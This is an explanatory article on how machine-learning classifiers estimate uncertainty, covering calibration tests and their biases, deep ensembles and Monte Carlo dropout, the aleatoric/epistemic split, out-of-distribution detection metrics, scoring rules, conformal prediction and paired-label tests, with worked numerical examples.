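# The reliability of machine-learning uncertainty estimates: calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

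## What a model's uncertainty estimate claims

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or X-rays, into a fixed list of classes. The last layer of a neural network classifier computes a score for each class. The softmax function then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities, and the largest of them as the model's confidence. A doctor who sees the output "pneumonia, 0.9" for an X-ray will want to know how reliable the 0.9 is.

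A model's uncertainty estimate could be read as a frequency. A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is correct, so that nine in ten predictions made at 0.9 are right, and six in ten of those made at 0.6. A doctor using the classifier to read X-rays might also want a warning, in the form of lower confidence, when the image shows an animal or comes from a machine unlike any in the training data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) wanted both properties and tested for them separately. To test for the second, they gave a network inputs from a different data set than the one it was trained on and checked whether its uncertainty was higher.

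Calibration describes an average over many inputs, so a calibrated model can still say little about a particular one. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A confident mistake also doesn't show that a classifier lacks calibration. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) print two photographs that an image classifier got wrong, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" with 83% confidence and the other "stone wall" with 88%. But a calibrated classifier is wrong on 17 of every 100 predictions that it makes at 83%. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a patient cares about the reliability of a test in her own case, which an average doesn't give her. And if an input belongs to none of the classes the model can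 choose from, no set of probabilities over those classes can be right, so calibration on familiar inputs doesn't answer the doctor's second question.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A probability of 0.5 can come from two different kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare the toss of a coin with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but they could look up the word (it means head), whereas they could not find out the result of the toss in advance. Uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric, which means it comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge. For a model, the missing knowledge concerns the true probabilities. TU Delft's *Uncertainty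 Classification* traces the terms to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

Engineers used the distinction long before machine-learning researchers did. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structures and their risk of failure, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) defined the two kinds of uncertainty relative to the person who builds the model. Uncertainty is epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' spelling) otherwise. Under this definition, engineers can use the labels to identify where more measurement could help. Real problems mix the two kinds. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind load on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from a finite record,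 so their description of the randomness is itself uncertain.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the model. A panel on seismic hazard agreed, in a report from the National Academies Press, that the classification depends on how the analyst represents earthquakes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same for classifiers. If a model sees only one feature of each input, two classes may overlap, and the uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric because more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Adding a second feature may separate the classes completely, which reduces aleatoric uncertainty. But the model then has more to learn and needs more data, so epistemic uncertainty rises.

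Hüllermeier and Waegeman also split epistemic uncertainty in two. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the chosen family of models contains a good answer at all. Approximation uncertainty is doubt about which member of the family is best, given limited data. Neural networks are so flexible that Hüllermeier and Waegeman are willing to neglect model uncertainty for them, which leaves approximation uncertainty. All of this assumes that the process that generated the training data does not change. Their example is a gambler who estimates a coin's bias from past tosses and can say how uncertain the estimate is, until somebody swaps the coin or adds a third outcome to the game. After that, they write, assessing the uncertainty becomes difficult, if not impossible. An X-ray of an animal poses the same problem for a model whose training data included none.

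Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, applied the distinction to deep networks for images. They defined aleatoric uncertainty as noise in the observations, from the sensor or from motion, and epistemic uncertainty as ignorance about the network's parameters, which enough data would remove. They argued that aleatoric uncertainty matters most with the large data sets of computer vision, because the data have already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. But they added that epistemic uncertainty can identify inputs from outside the training data, which aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot do, and much later work depends on this point.

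### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

A single probability cannot show which kind of uncertainty produced it. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half. Someone who knows nothing about the coin, and so treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, also arrives at one half by averaging over the possible biases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that this average hides the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Recovering it requires looking at the separate predictions that went into the average, which takes more than one model.

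In principle, a Bayesian method can identify which networks are plausible. It starts with a prior distribution over all possible weights, updates it on the training data, and predicts by averaging over the resulting posterior distribution. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a real network. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles instead produce a handful of plausible networks with relatively little computation.

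*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) illustrates how a single network can be overconfident on inputs outside the range of its training data. Within that range, the network has learned a curve that separates two classes. Beyond it, the curve continues, and softmax turns its large values into probabilities near 1. Many other curves would have fitted the data as well. If they diverge beyond the data, the average of their softmax outputs will be less extreme than any one of them. Gal and Ghahramani's four-step procedure gets several curves from one network by reusing dropout, a technique against overfitting that sets randomly chosen units to zero during training.

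1. Train the network with dropout before every layer of weights.
2. At test time leave dropout on. Run the same input through the network T times, with a fresh random choice of units to zero on each pass.
3. Average the T outputs. The average is the prediction.
4. Treat the spread of the T outputs as the model's uncertainty.

Practitioners normally turn dropout off at test time and rescale the weights, which gives one output and no spread. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the network several times, so it works on any existing network trained with dropout. Its Bayesian justification is a proof that training with dropout approximates inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. Each random choice of units then counts as an approximate draw from the posterior.

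Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted that dropout approximates a Bayesian posterior. They argued that any sensible approximation has to depend on the training data, while practitioners may well set the dropout rate without using the data. They thought dropout was more plausibly an average over many networks that share weights. This suggested averaging over networks that share no weights, which is the idea of a deep ensemble.

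1. Set up M networks of the same design, each with its own random starting weights. The recommended M is 5.
2. Train each network separately on the full training set, in its own random order. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, a score for probabilistic forecasts that is best, on average, when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The usual log loss is one.
3. Optionally, add a slightly altered copy of each training example, shifted in a direction that raises the loss.
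4. Average the M probability vectors with equal weight.

Older ensemble methods often train each member on a random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues did not, because such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and deep networks do better with more. Their ensemble members therefore differ only in their starting weights and the order of their data. If the data, the design or the loss pushes every training run toward the same mistake, all five networks will make it.

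### Splitting the total

The standard way to turn several outputs into two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For class probabilities $p_c$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c ,$$

in bits. With two classes, entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 bit when the two are even. Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the outputs of M networks, or of M dropout passes, for the same input. Then

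$$\underbrace{H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right)}_{\text{total entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{average member entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}} .$$

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits the formal version to *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg and colleagues, 2017), which used it to choose training data and to control risk in reinforcement learning. The average member entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty. According to *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025), mutual information does so because it equals the drop in uncertainty about the label that would come from learning the right parameters, which in an ensemble means learning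 which member to trust. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) equates mutual information with disagreement among the members, and "disagreement" is the shorter name for it.

An example with three members and two classes illustrates the formula. The first column below gives the probability that each member assigns to class A.

| Members' outputs | Averaged output | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
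|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.5, 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.39 bits | 0.61 bits |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The first two rows have the same averaged output and total entropy, and differ only in how that entropy is split. When all three members output 0.5, they agree that the two labels are equally likely. When they output 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, most of the uncertainty is about which network is right. The thesis *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) gives a similar example with three classes, in which disagreement is 0 when the passes agree and 1.09 when they conflict. The second value is roughly ln 3, the maximum for three classes when entropy is measured with natural logarithms.

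Suppose that class A is cats, class B is dogs, and the input behind the last row is a photograph of a lorry. Total entropy is about 0.08 bits and disagreement is 0, the same as for an easy photograph of a cat. No score computed from these three outputs could show that the lorry is unfamiliar. If all three members had output 0.5 for the lorry, total entropy would have been high, but disagreement would still have been 0.

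The formula can also distinguish the two coins. For the coin known to be fair, disagreement is 0. For the coin of unknown bias, total entropy is again 1 bit, the average entropy over all biases is about 0.72 bits, and disagreement is about 0.28 bits. Oddly, this is less than half the disagreement among the three conflicting networks, even though nothing is known about the coin's bias. Researchers still dispute whether mutual information is the right definition of epistemic uncertainty. When the prediction is a number instead of a class, Kendall and Gal use variances in the same way. The total is the variance of the members' predictions plus the average of the noise variances that the members output.

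### The hypothesis under test

None of this arithmetic involves the training data. Inferring from the members' disagreement that an input is unfamiliar requires a further, empirical assumption that members agree where the data constrained them and diverge elsewhere. Kirsch states this expectation for Bayesian networks, whose predictions should be concentrated for inputs similar to the training data and spread out for inputs from another distribution.

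The assumption looks natural in an idealised case where the data are noise-free and we keep every model in some family that classifies all of them correctly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe this set, known as the version space. If all the models in it give a new input the same class, the answer is settled, and if they disagree, it is open. More data can only shrink the set. But the choice of family matters as much as the data. In one of their drawings, every straight line that separates the two classes puts a new point on the positive side. If curved boundaries are also allowed, some of them put the point on the negative side with the same data.

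Five trained networks are only a small part of the version space, and all five come from the same training procedure. If that procedure tends to produce similar solutions, the five can give the same prediction at a point where predictions across the full version space would differ, and their agreement then reflects the procedure. Researchers have to measure whether random starting weights or random dropout produce enough variety away from the data.

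### What the signal is for

The most direct use of an uncertainty estimate is selective prediction, in which a model gives no answer on its most uncertain inputs and evaluators score it on the rest. Gal and Ghahramani suggest passing the unanswered cases to a person, for instance in a post office that sorts letters by zip code. The software package and benchmark *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) ranks inputs by total uncertainty for this task. That seems sensible, since noise and the model's ignorance can each make a prediction, such as a medical diagnosis, unreliable.

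The split does matter when choosing which data to label. In active learning, the model starts from a few labelled examples, and an uncertainty score determines which inputs people label next. A label for the input in the first row of the table would record one more coin toss, while a label for the input in the second row would be evidence against at least one of the networks. Total entropy is 1 bit for both, so using it to choose inputs would waste labelling effort on the first.

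An uncertainty estimate can also serve as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Hofman and colleagues describe OOD detection as the usual stand-in for a test of epistemic uncertainty, on the reasoning that an input from a distribution the model was not trained on is the prototypical case of ignorance.

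"Different distribution" includes both covariate shift and semantic shift. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but leaves their labels valid, as when a classifier trained on clear photographs of cats and dogs receives photographs taken in fog. Ideally, the classifier would still recognise the animals and stay calibrated. Semantic shift is the arrival of classes the model never learned, such as the lorry. Every available answer is then wrong, so the best outcome is a refusal.

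Unfamiliar inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the training data, from near OOD inputs, which are very similar to it, to far OOD inputs, which have little in common with it. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a wolf would be near OOD and a page of text far OOD. In benchmarks, researchers separate the two by choosing different data sets for each. Hofman and colleagues use ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, as the familiar data. Their near OOD data are the image sets SSB-hard and NINCO, and their far OOD data are iNaturalist and Textures.

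Evaluators score a detector by computing its uncertainty for familiar and unfamiliar test inputs and measuring how well those values separate the two groups. The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input has a higher value than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose four familiar inputs have disagreements of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.40 bits, and four unfamiliar ones have 0.03, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60. The unfamiliar input has the higher value in 13 of the 16 possible familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.81.

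The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all eight numbers by a thousand leaves it at 0.81, even though every value is then close to zero. A score can therefore detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly without being meaningful as a probability. Conversely, a calibration test on familiar data contains no unfamiliar inputs, so a model can pass it regardless of what it outputs for lorries.

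AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use because they reject half of the familiar inputs. FPR@95 uses only the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and measures the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted at that threshold. (FPR stands for false positive rate, where "familiar" is the positive answer.) If the detector accepts 40 of 100 unfamiliar images, FPR@95 is 40%; lower is better. Two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in FPR@95, which is the more informative measure for a hospital that has the capacity to send one familiar scan in twenty to a specialist.

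## How to test calibration

A classifier outputs one probability per class, so an evaluator testing its calibration must first decide which probabilities to check.

### Three definitions of calibration

Calibration is usually tested on the top prediction. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if, among all inputs for which its largest probability is 0.8, the class with that probability is correct 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value. This definition ignores the smaller probabilities. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that assigns a patient a 50% chance of a benign tumour, 10% of an aggressive cancer and 40% of one of many other conditions. If half of the patients with this output have a benign tumour, the top prediction is calibrated, even if 30% of them have the aggressive cancer. The definition also pools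 the classes, so a classifier that predicts "cat" and "dog" equally often at 0.8 counts as calibrated at that value if 90% of the "cat" predictions and 70% of the "dog" predictions are correct.

Class-wise calibration rules out both failures. Of all the inputs to which the model gives a 10% chance of aggressive cancer, 10% must be aggressive cancer, and the same must hold for every class and every probability. Kumar and colleagues call this marginal calibration.

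The strictest definition concerns the whole probability vector. Among inputs that receive exactly the same list of probabilities, the classes must occur in those proportions. If $f(X)$ is the model's output for input $X$, and $Y$ is the true class, this means

$$P(Y = k \mid f(X) = z) = z_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every output } z .$$

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *T-Cal* that whole-vector calibration is stronger than the other two kinds. The inputs that get 0.8 for "cat" can be divided into smaller groups, each sharing the same full vector. If 80% of the inputs in every group are cats, then 80% of all these inputs are cats.

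Class-wise calibration is usually stricter than top-prediction calibration, but it does not always guarantee it. A class with a probability above 0.5 must be the top prediction, so class-wise calibration guarantees that top predictions above 0.5 are calibrated. Top predictions with lower probabilities can be miscalibrated even when class-wise calibration holds, for example in a classifier with three classes and three equally common kinds of input.

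| Output for A, B, C | True frequencies of A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |

The classifier gives class A a probability of 0.4 in the first two rows, where its true frequencies of 0.3 and 0.5 average 0.4. The other predicted probabilities also match their average true frequencies, so the classifier is calibrated for each class. But its top prediction in the first row has a confidence of 0.4 and is right only 30% of the time. Whole-vector calibration fails in all three rows.

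Testing stricter definitions of calibration takes more data. To check the whole vector of predicted probabilities, an evaluator has to group inputs with similar vectors, and the number of groups grows quickly with the number of classes. Lee and colleagues use ten divisions per dimension, which gives 10 groups for two classes, 100 for three and a billion for ten. This is one reason most published figures cover only the top prediction.

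### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Even for the top prediction, a network rarely outputs exactly the same confidence twice. Evaluators therefore sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point per bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, up to noise, and points below the diagonal show overconfidence. Here are 1,000 predictions in three bins:

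| Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. With $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions in bin $b$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr| = 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.056 .$$

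On average, the stated confidence is off by 5.6 percentage points. Some researchers square the gaps before averaging them, then take the square root of the average, which gives large gaps more weight. That method gives 6.4 percentage points here, so two papers that both report a "calibration error" may be reporting different quantities.

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits ECE into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which are 0.050 and 0.006 in this example. The gap between average confidence (0.80) and overall accuracy (0.756) is only 0.044, because the underconfident bin offsets part of the overconfidence.

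### Why the binned estimate is biased

Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds 50 of its predictions, all at 0.8. We expect 40 to be right, but chance will often make it 37 or 43. The standard deviation of the accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 50} \approx 0.057$, and the average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is about 0.8 times that, or 0.045. ECE counts a gap in either direction as error, so these gaps do not cancel across bins. If every bin is like this one, the measured ECE will be about 0.045 even though the model's true calibration error is zero. With 5,000 predictions per bin, it would still be about 0.0045.

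Binning can also hide error. Suppose half of the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.85, and the other half have confidence 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.75. Both averages are 0.80, so the bin shows no gap, although the confidence of every prediction is off by 0.10. Kumar and colleagues prove that with unlimited data a binned estimate never exceeds the true error and can fall far below it. For any choice of bins, there is a case where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. When they measured a recalibrated image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, and finer bins gave at least twice as much.

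Narrow bins reveal errors that wide bins hide, but they contain fewer predictions and are therefore noisier. With a finite sample, the estimated calibration error can thus be too high or too low. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten trained image classifiers, which gave them artificial models whose true calibration error they could compute. They then drew samples from these models and compared the estimated errors with the true ones. The best number of bins grew with the sample size. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it harder to show that a method has achieved calibration.

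### Better estimates and a formal test

Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of predictions instead of equal widths. Modern classifiers give most inputs a confidence near 1, so equal-width bins put most predictions in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty. Every binned estimator they tried had less bias with equal-count bins.

They also propose a rule for choosing the number of bins. The evaluator adds bins one at a time while accuracy still rises with confidence from each bin to the next, and stops at the first fall, which they assume is noise. Across all their simulations, this "sweep" estimator had about 30% less average bias than the best older alternative, although the older one did better on perfectly calibrated models. If a model's accuracy really falls as its confidence rises, the sweep will stop too early and average out the error.

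The older alternative comes from meteorology. Kumar and colleagues analysed it for the squared error, where it subtracts from each bin an estimate of what noise alone would contribute. For a bin with $n_b$ predictions at confidence $s$ and an observed accuracy of $\hat y$, the corrected squared gap is

$$(s - \hat y)^2 - \frac{\hat y (1 - \hat y)}{n_b - 1} .$$

If 42 of the 50 predictions in the earlier bin at 0.8 are right, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the correction is 0.0027, which leaves −0.0011. If only 35 are right, the squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.0043, which leaves 0.0057. For a calibrated model, the negative and positive values cancel across bins, whereas the uncorrected squared gaps would add up. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the data needed for a given relative accuracy grow with the square root of the number of bins rather than with the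 number itself. Using a hundred times as many bins then takes roughly ten times as much data instead of a hundred times as much.

But the correction does not account for errors that cancel inside a bin. Kumar and colleagues show that no method can measure the calibration error of a model with continuous outputs unless we assume that accuracy varies smoothly with confidence, which they regard as unverifiable. They therefore change the model by fitting a smooth recalibration function to held-out data, dividing its outputs into equal-count bins, and replacing each output with the average for its bin. The model then has a limited number of possible outputs, all of which can be checked, but its predictions lose some detail.

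An estimate of calibration error can be low or high by chance, so Lee and colleagues use a hypothesis test called T-Cal. Its null hypothesis is perfect calibration, which it rejects if a corrected squared error is larger than chance would explain. T-Cal repeats the calculation with 2, 4, 8 and more bins to find both broad and narrow errors, and it uses a stricter threshold to account for the repeated tests.

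They also show why the noise correction matters. In one of their constructed examples, a calibrated model has a larger average uncorrected error than an underconfident one. The underconfident model's labels are less random than its probabilities imply, so noise adds less to its uncorrected error.

A network can fail a calibration test even when its ECE is lower than that of a network that passes. Among the networks that Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one failed with a measured ECE of 0.62% and another passed with 1.13%, both after the same kind of recalibration.

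Passing a calibration test means only that the data contain no significant evidence of miscalibration. Lee and colleagues prove that no test can reliably detect miscalibration from a finite sample if the error can be any continuous function of confidence. Even when the error varies smoothly, detecting small errors takes a lot of data. Under a standard smoothness condition (a limit on the slope), halving the smallest detectable error takes nearly 6 times as much data for two classes and about 90 times as much for all the predicted probabilities of a ten-class model. In two-class simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 samples the tests reliably detected only errors above 10%.

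Berta and colleagues dispense with bins. They train a second model to predict the true label from the classifier's output alone, and use it on held-out data to judge whether each stated probability is too low or too high. Write $f$ for the stated probability, $y$ for the outcome (1 or 0) and $g$ for the second model's probability. Their estimate, V-ECE, is the average of

$$\text{sign}(g - f)\,(y - f) .$$

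The expected value of this product is the true gap if $g$ is on the correct side of $f$, and minus the gap if it is on the wrong side. In the example with 1,000 predictions, a second model that is on the correct side for all three groups gives 0.056, while one that wrongly classifies the group at 0.60 as overconfident gives 0.044. Mistakes can only lower the expected result, so V-ECE is, on average, a lower bound on the true error. For a calibrated model every gap is zero, so the expected value is zero whichever side $g$ is on.

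Berta and colleagues measured how much error V-ECE misses by taking the outputs of 344 real classifiers and drawing new labels from known probabilities. V-ECE recovered a median of 84% of the true absolute error with two classes and 72% with more. For squared error, the medians were only 37% and 30%, because the second model must estimate the size of each gap correctly as well as its direction. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate estimator they tested. With two classes, plain ECE with 15 equal-count bins did about as well on absolute error. V-ECE cannot detect an error that the second model fails to learn, so a result near zero is weaker evidence than a clearly positive one.

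### Log loss and the Brier score

All of these methods use only the model's outputs and the labels, and a useless model can pass them. For example, a model that always outputs the base rates (the overall frequencies of the classes) makes the same prediction for every input, yet it is calibrated under all three definitions, including the one for the whole vector.

A proper scoring rule penalises this kind of emptiness as well as miscalibration. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the class that occurred. The Brier score for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome $y$, again 1 or 0. If the true probability is $q$, the expected Brier score is

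$$\mathbb{E}\,(p - y)^2 = (p - q)^2 + q(1 - q) .$$

The second term does not depend on the forecast and the first is smallest at $p = q$, so a forecaster does best by reporting the true probability. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The log loss (with natural logarithms) is 4.6 when the forecast gives the true class a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 when it gives 0.0001, while the Brier score of a single forecast never exceeds 1.

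Meteorologists split the Brier score into three parts. Group the forecasts by their value, and let $s_b$ be the forecast in group $b$, $\bar y_b$ the frequency of the outcome in that group and $\bar y$ its overall frequency. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(s_b - \bar y_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar y_b - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1 - \bar y)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}} .$$

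Reliability is the squared calibration error, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is higher when the forecasts separate cases where the outcome is common from cases where it is rare. Outcome uncertainty depends on the data, not the model. The split into these three terms is exact only if all forecasts in a group are equal.

The table applies this to the 1,000 predictions, where the outcome is whether the top prediction was right. The second row replaces the three confidences with the observed accuracies, and the third uses the overall accuracy for every input.

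| Confidences | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.056 | 0.0041 | 0.0148 | 0.1845 | 0.1738 |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.0148 | 0.1845 | 0.1697 |
| always 0.756 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1845 | 0.1845 |

The constant forecast has a lower ECE than the original model but the worst Brier score of the three, because the original model's resolution improves its score by more than its miscalibration worsens it. Recalibration improves the original model's Brier score by 0.0041, which is exactly the reliability term. Likewise, for log loss and other proper scores, the calibration error equals the improvement from the best possible recalibration. Berta and colleagues extended this identity to the absolute error used in ECE.

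The score does not measure how much of the remaining 0.1697 could be removed. This remainder may come from truly random outcomes or from inputs that a better model would tell apart.

### Coverage and conformal prediction

When the prediction is a number, such as a house price, the model can give its uncertainty as an interval. The counterpart of calibration is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, which should be 90% for a model's 90% intervals. An ensemble that outputs a mean and a variance can form a 90% interval by assuming a normal distribution and taking 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the mean. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the measured coverage is about one percentage point, so a result of 89% is consistent with the claimed 90%, but 85% is not.

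A predicted distribution with the wrong shape can have accurate 90% intervals but inaccurate 50% intervals, so checking coverage at one level is not enough. To check all levels at once, for each case evaluators compute the share of the predicted distribution that lies below the true value. If the predictions are calibrated, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Like calibration, good coverage is easy to achieve with uninformative predictions. A model that gives the same interval for every sale, spanning the middle 90% of all sale prices, has about 90% coverage, so a report of coverage also has to include the average interval width. Proper scoring rules exist for numerical predictions too, and they reward narrow intervals as long as the coverage is right.

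Conformal prediction constructs intervals with guaranteed coverage from any model, even a badly calibrated one. In the simplest version, the user computes a trained model's absolute error on each of $n$ cases it has not seen. To get coverage of at least $1 - \alpha$, the user sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. For a model that predicts house prices, with 99 houses and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest error. If it is £30,000, the interval for the next house is the predicted price plus or minus £30,000.

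The proof uses the errors of the 99 houses and that of the new one. If all orderings of these 100 errors are equally likely, the new error has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest (ignoring ties), and in that case the interval contains the price. The condition on the orderings is called exchangeability. It holds if all 100 houses are random draws from the same population, but not if prices rise after the user has computed the errors or if the new house is in another city.

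The guarantee also holds only on average across houses. If one house in ten is a castle, a method that always covers ordinary houses and never covers castles has 90% coverage. For a classifier, conformal prediction produces a set of classes that contains the true one with the chosen probability. But the set can contain only classes the model has learned, so it is always wrong for an input from any other class, such as the lorry.

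### Testing epistemic uncertainty with two labels per input

None of the tests described so far can check how a model divides its uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a broken bone needs a cast. The scans for which the model outputs 0.5 might all be truly ambiguous, like the toss of a fair coin, in which case the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. Or half might show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly don't. If the model cannot distinguish the two groups, the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. When each scan has only one label, half of the labels are "cast" in both cases, so the model is calibrated in both.

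A second, independent label for each scan separates the two. For ambiguous scans, the labels agree half of the time, as two tosses of a fair coin would. For the hidden mix of clear cases, they always agree. More generally, if the true probabilities $q$ of these scans average 0.5,

$$P(\text{two labels agree}) = \mathbb{E}\,[q^2 + (1-q)^2] = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q) .$$

An agreement rate of 60% would mean a variance of 0.05, so that the true probabilities typically differ from the forecast by about 0.22.

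When each input has only one label, evaluators can prove that a model is missing something by finding a better model. For example, a second model might separate the two kinds of scan and get a lower (better) Brier score. But failing to find a better model does not show that there is nothing left to learn. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that, without further assumptions, single labels are not enough in general to determine the distance between a model's probabilities and the true ones.

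Their own method is to train a model on pairs of labels. The model predicts the first label, then predicts the second after seeing the first. They compare it to a student who may look at a neighbour's answer, which helps only a student who doesn't already know. Let $p(y)$ be the model's probability for answer $y$, and $p(y \mid y)$ its probability for $y$ after it has seen that the first answer was $y$. The estimated variance of the true probability is

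$$p(y)\,\bigl(p(y \mid y) - p(y)\bigr) .$$

If a coin is known to be fair, the model's probability of heads stays at 0.5 after one heads, so the variance estimate is $0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.5) = 0$. If the coin is known to have either two heads or two tails, the probability rises from 0.5 to 1 after one heads, and the estimate is $0.5 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.25$. Johnson and colleagues prove that this variance is correct on average whenever the model is calibrated in the ordinary sense on pairs of outcomes. They call a model second-order calibrated if its forecast and variance are both correct.

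Paired labels can also test a model that was trained in the usual way. For an input with true probability $q$ and forecast $p$, two independent labels satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,[(y_1 - p)(y_2 - p)] = (p - q)^2 .$$

The noise in the two labels is independent, so it averages out of the product and leaves the model's regret under the Brier score. This regret is the part of the model's expected error that the best possible predictor would not make. The product's average over many inputs can be compared directly with the model's reported epistemic variance. Johnson and colleagues use the product to correct that reported variance and to derive intervals for the true probabilities that hold without assumptions about the form of those probabilities.

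One study compared several methods on photographs that more than 50 people had each labelled. An ensemble of eight networks gave an average epistemic variance of 0.014, but its actual squared distance from the human label frequencies was 0.053. On a harder version, with the centre of each image scrambled and extra classes added, the ensemble's variance was still 0.014, but the squared distance was 0.148. Its ordinary calibration error was about 0.03 both times, so an ordinary calibration test would have missed the change. The eight networks largely agreed with one another but shared the same errors, which can happen when networks are trained by the same procedure. The best model trained on pairs gave estimates close to the actual values, with 0.054 against 0.052 on the original version and 0.153 against 0.150 on the harder one.

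Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea from the variance to the full spread of predictions. If an ensemble's members output 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01, this can be read as a claim that, among all inputs that receive this output, the true probability is 0.99 for a third, 0.5 for another third and 0.01 for the rest. The ensemble is higher-order calibrated if such claims are correct. Its average member entropy then equals the true average noise in those inputs, and its mutual information equals the true spread of their probabilities around the mean, which gives the entropy formula a testable meaning.

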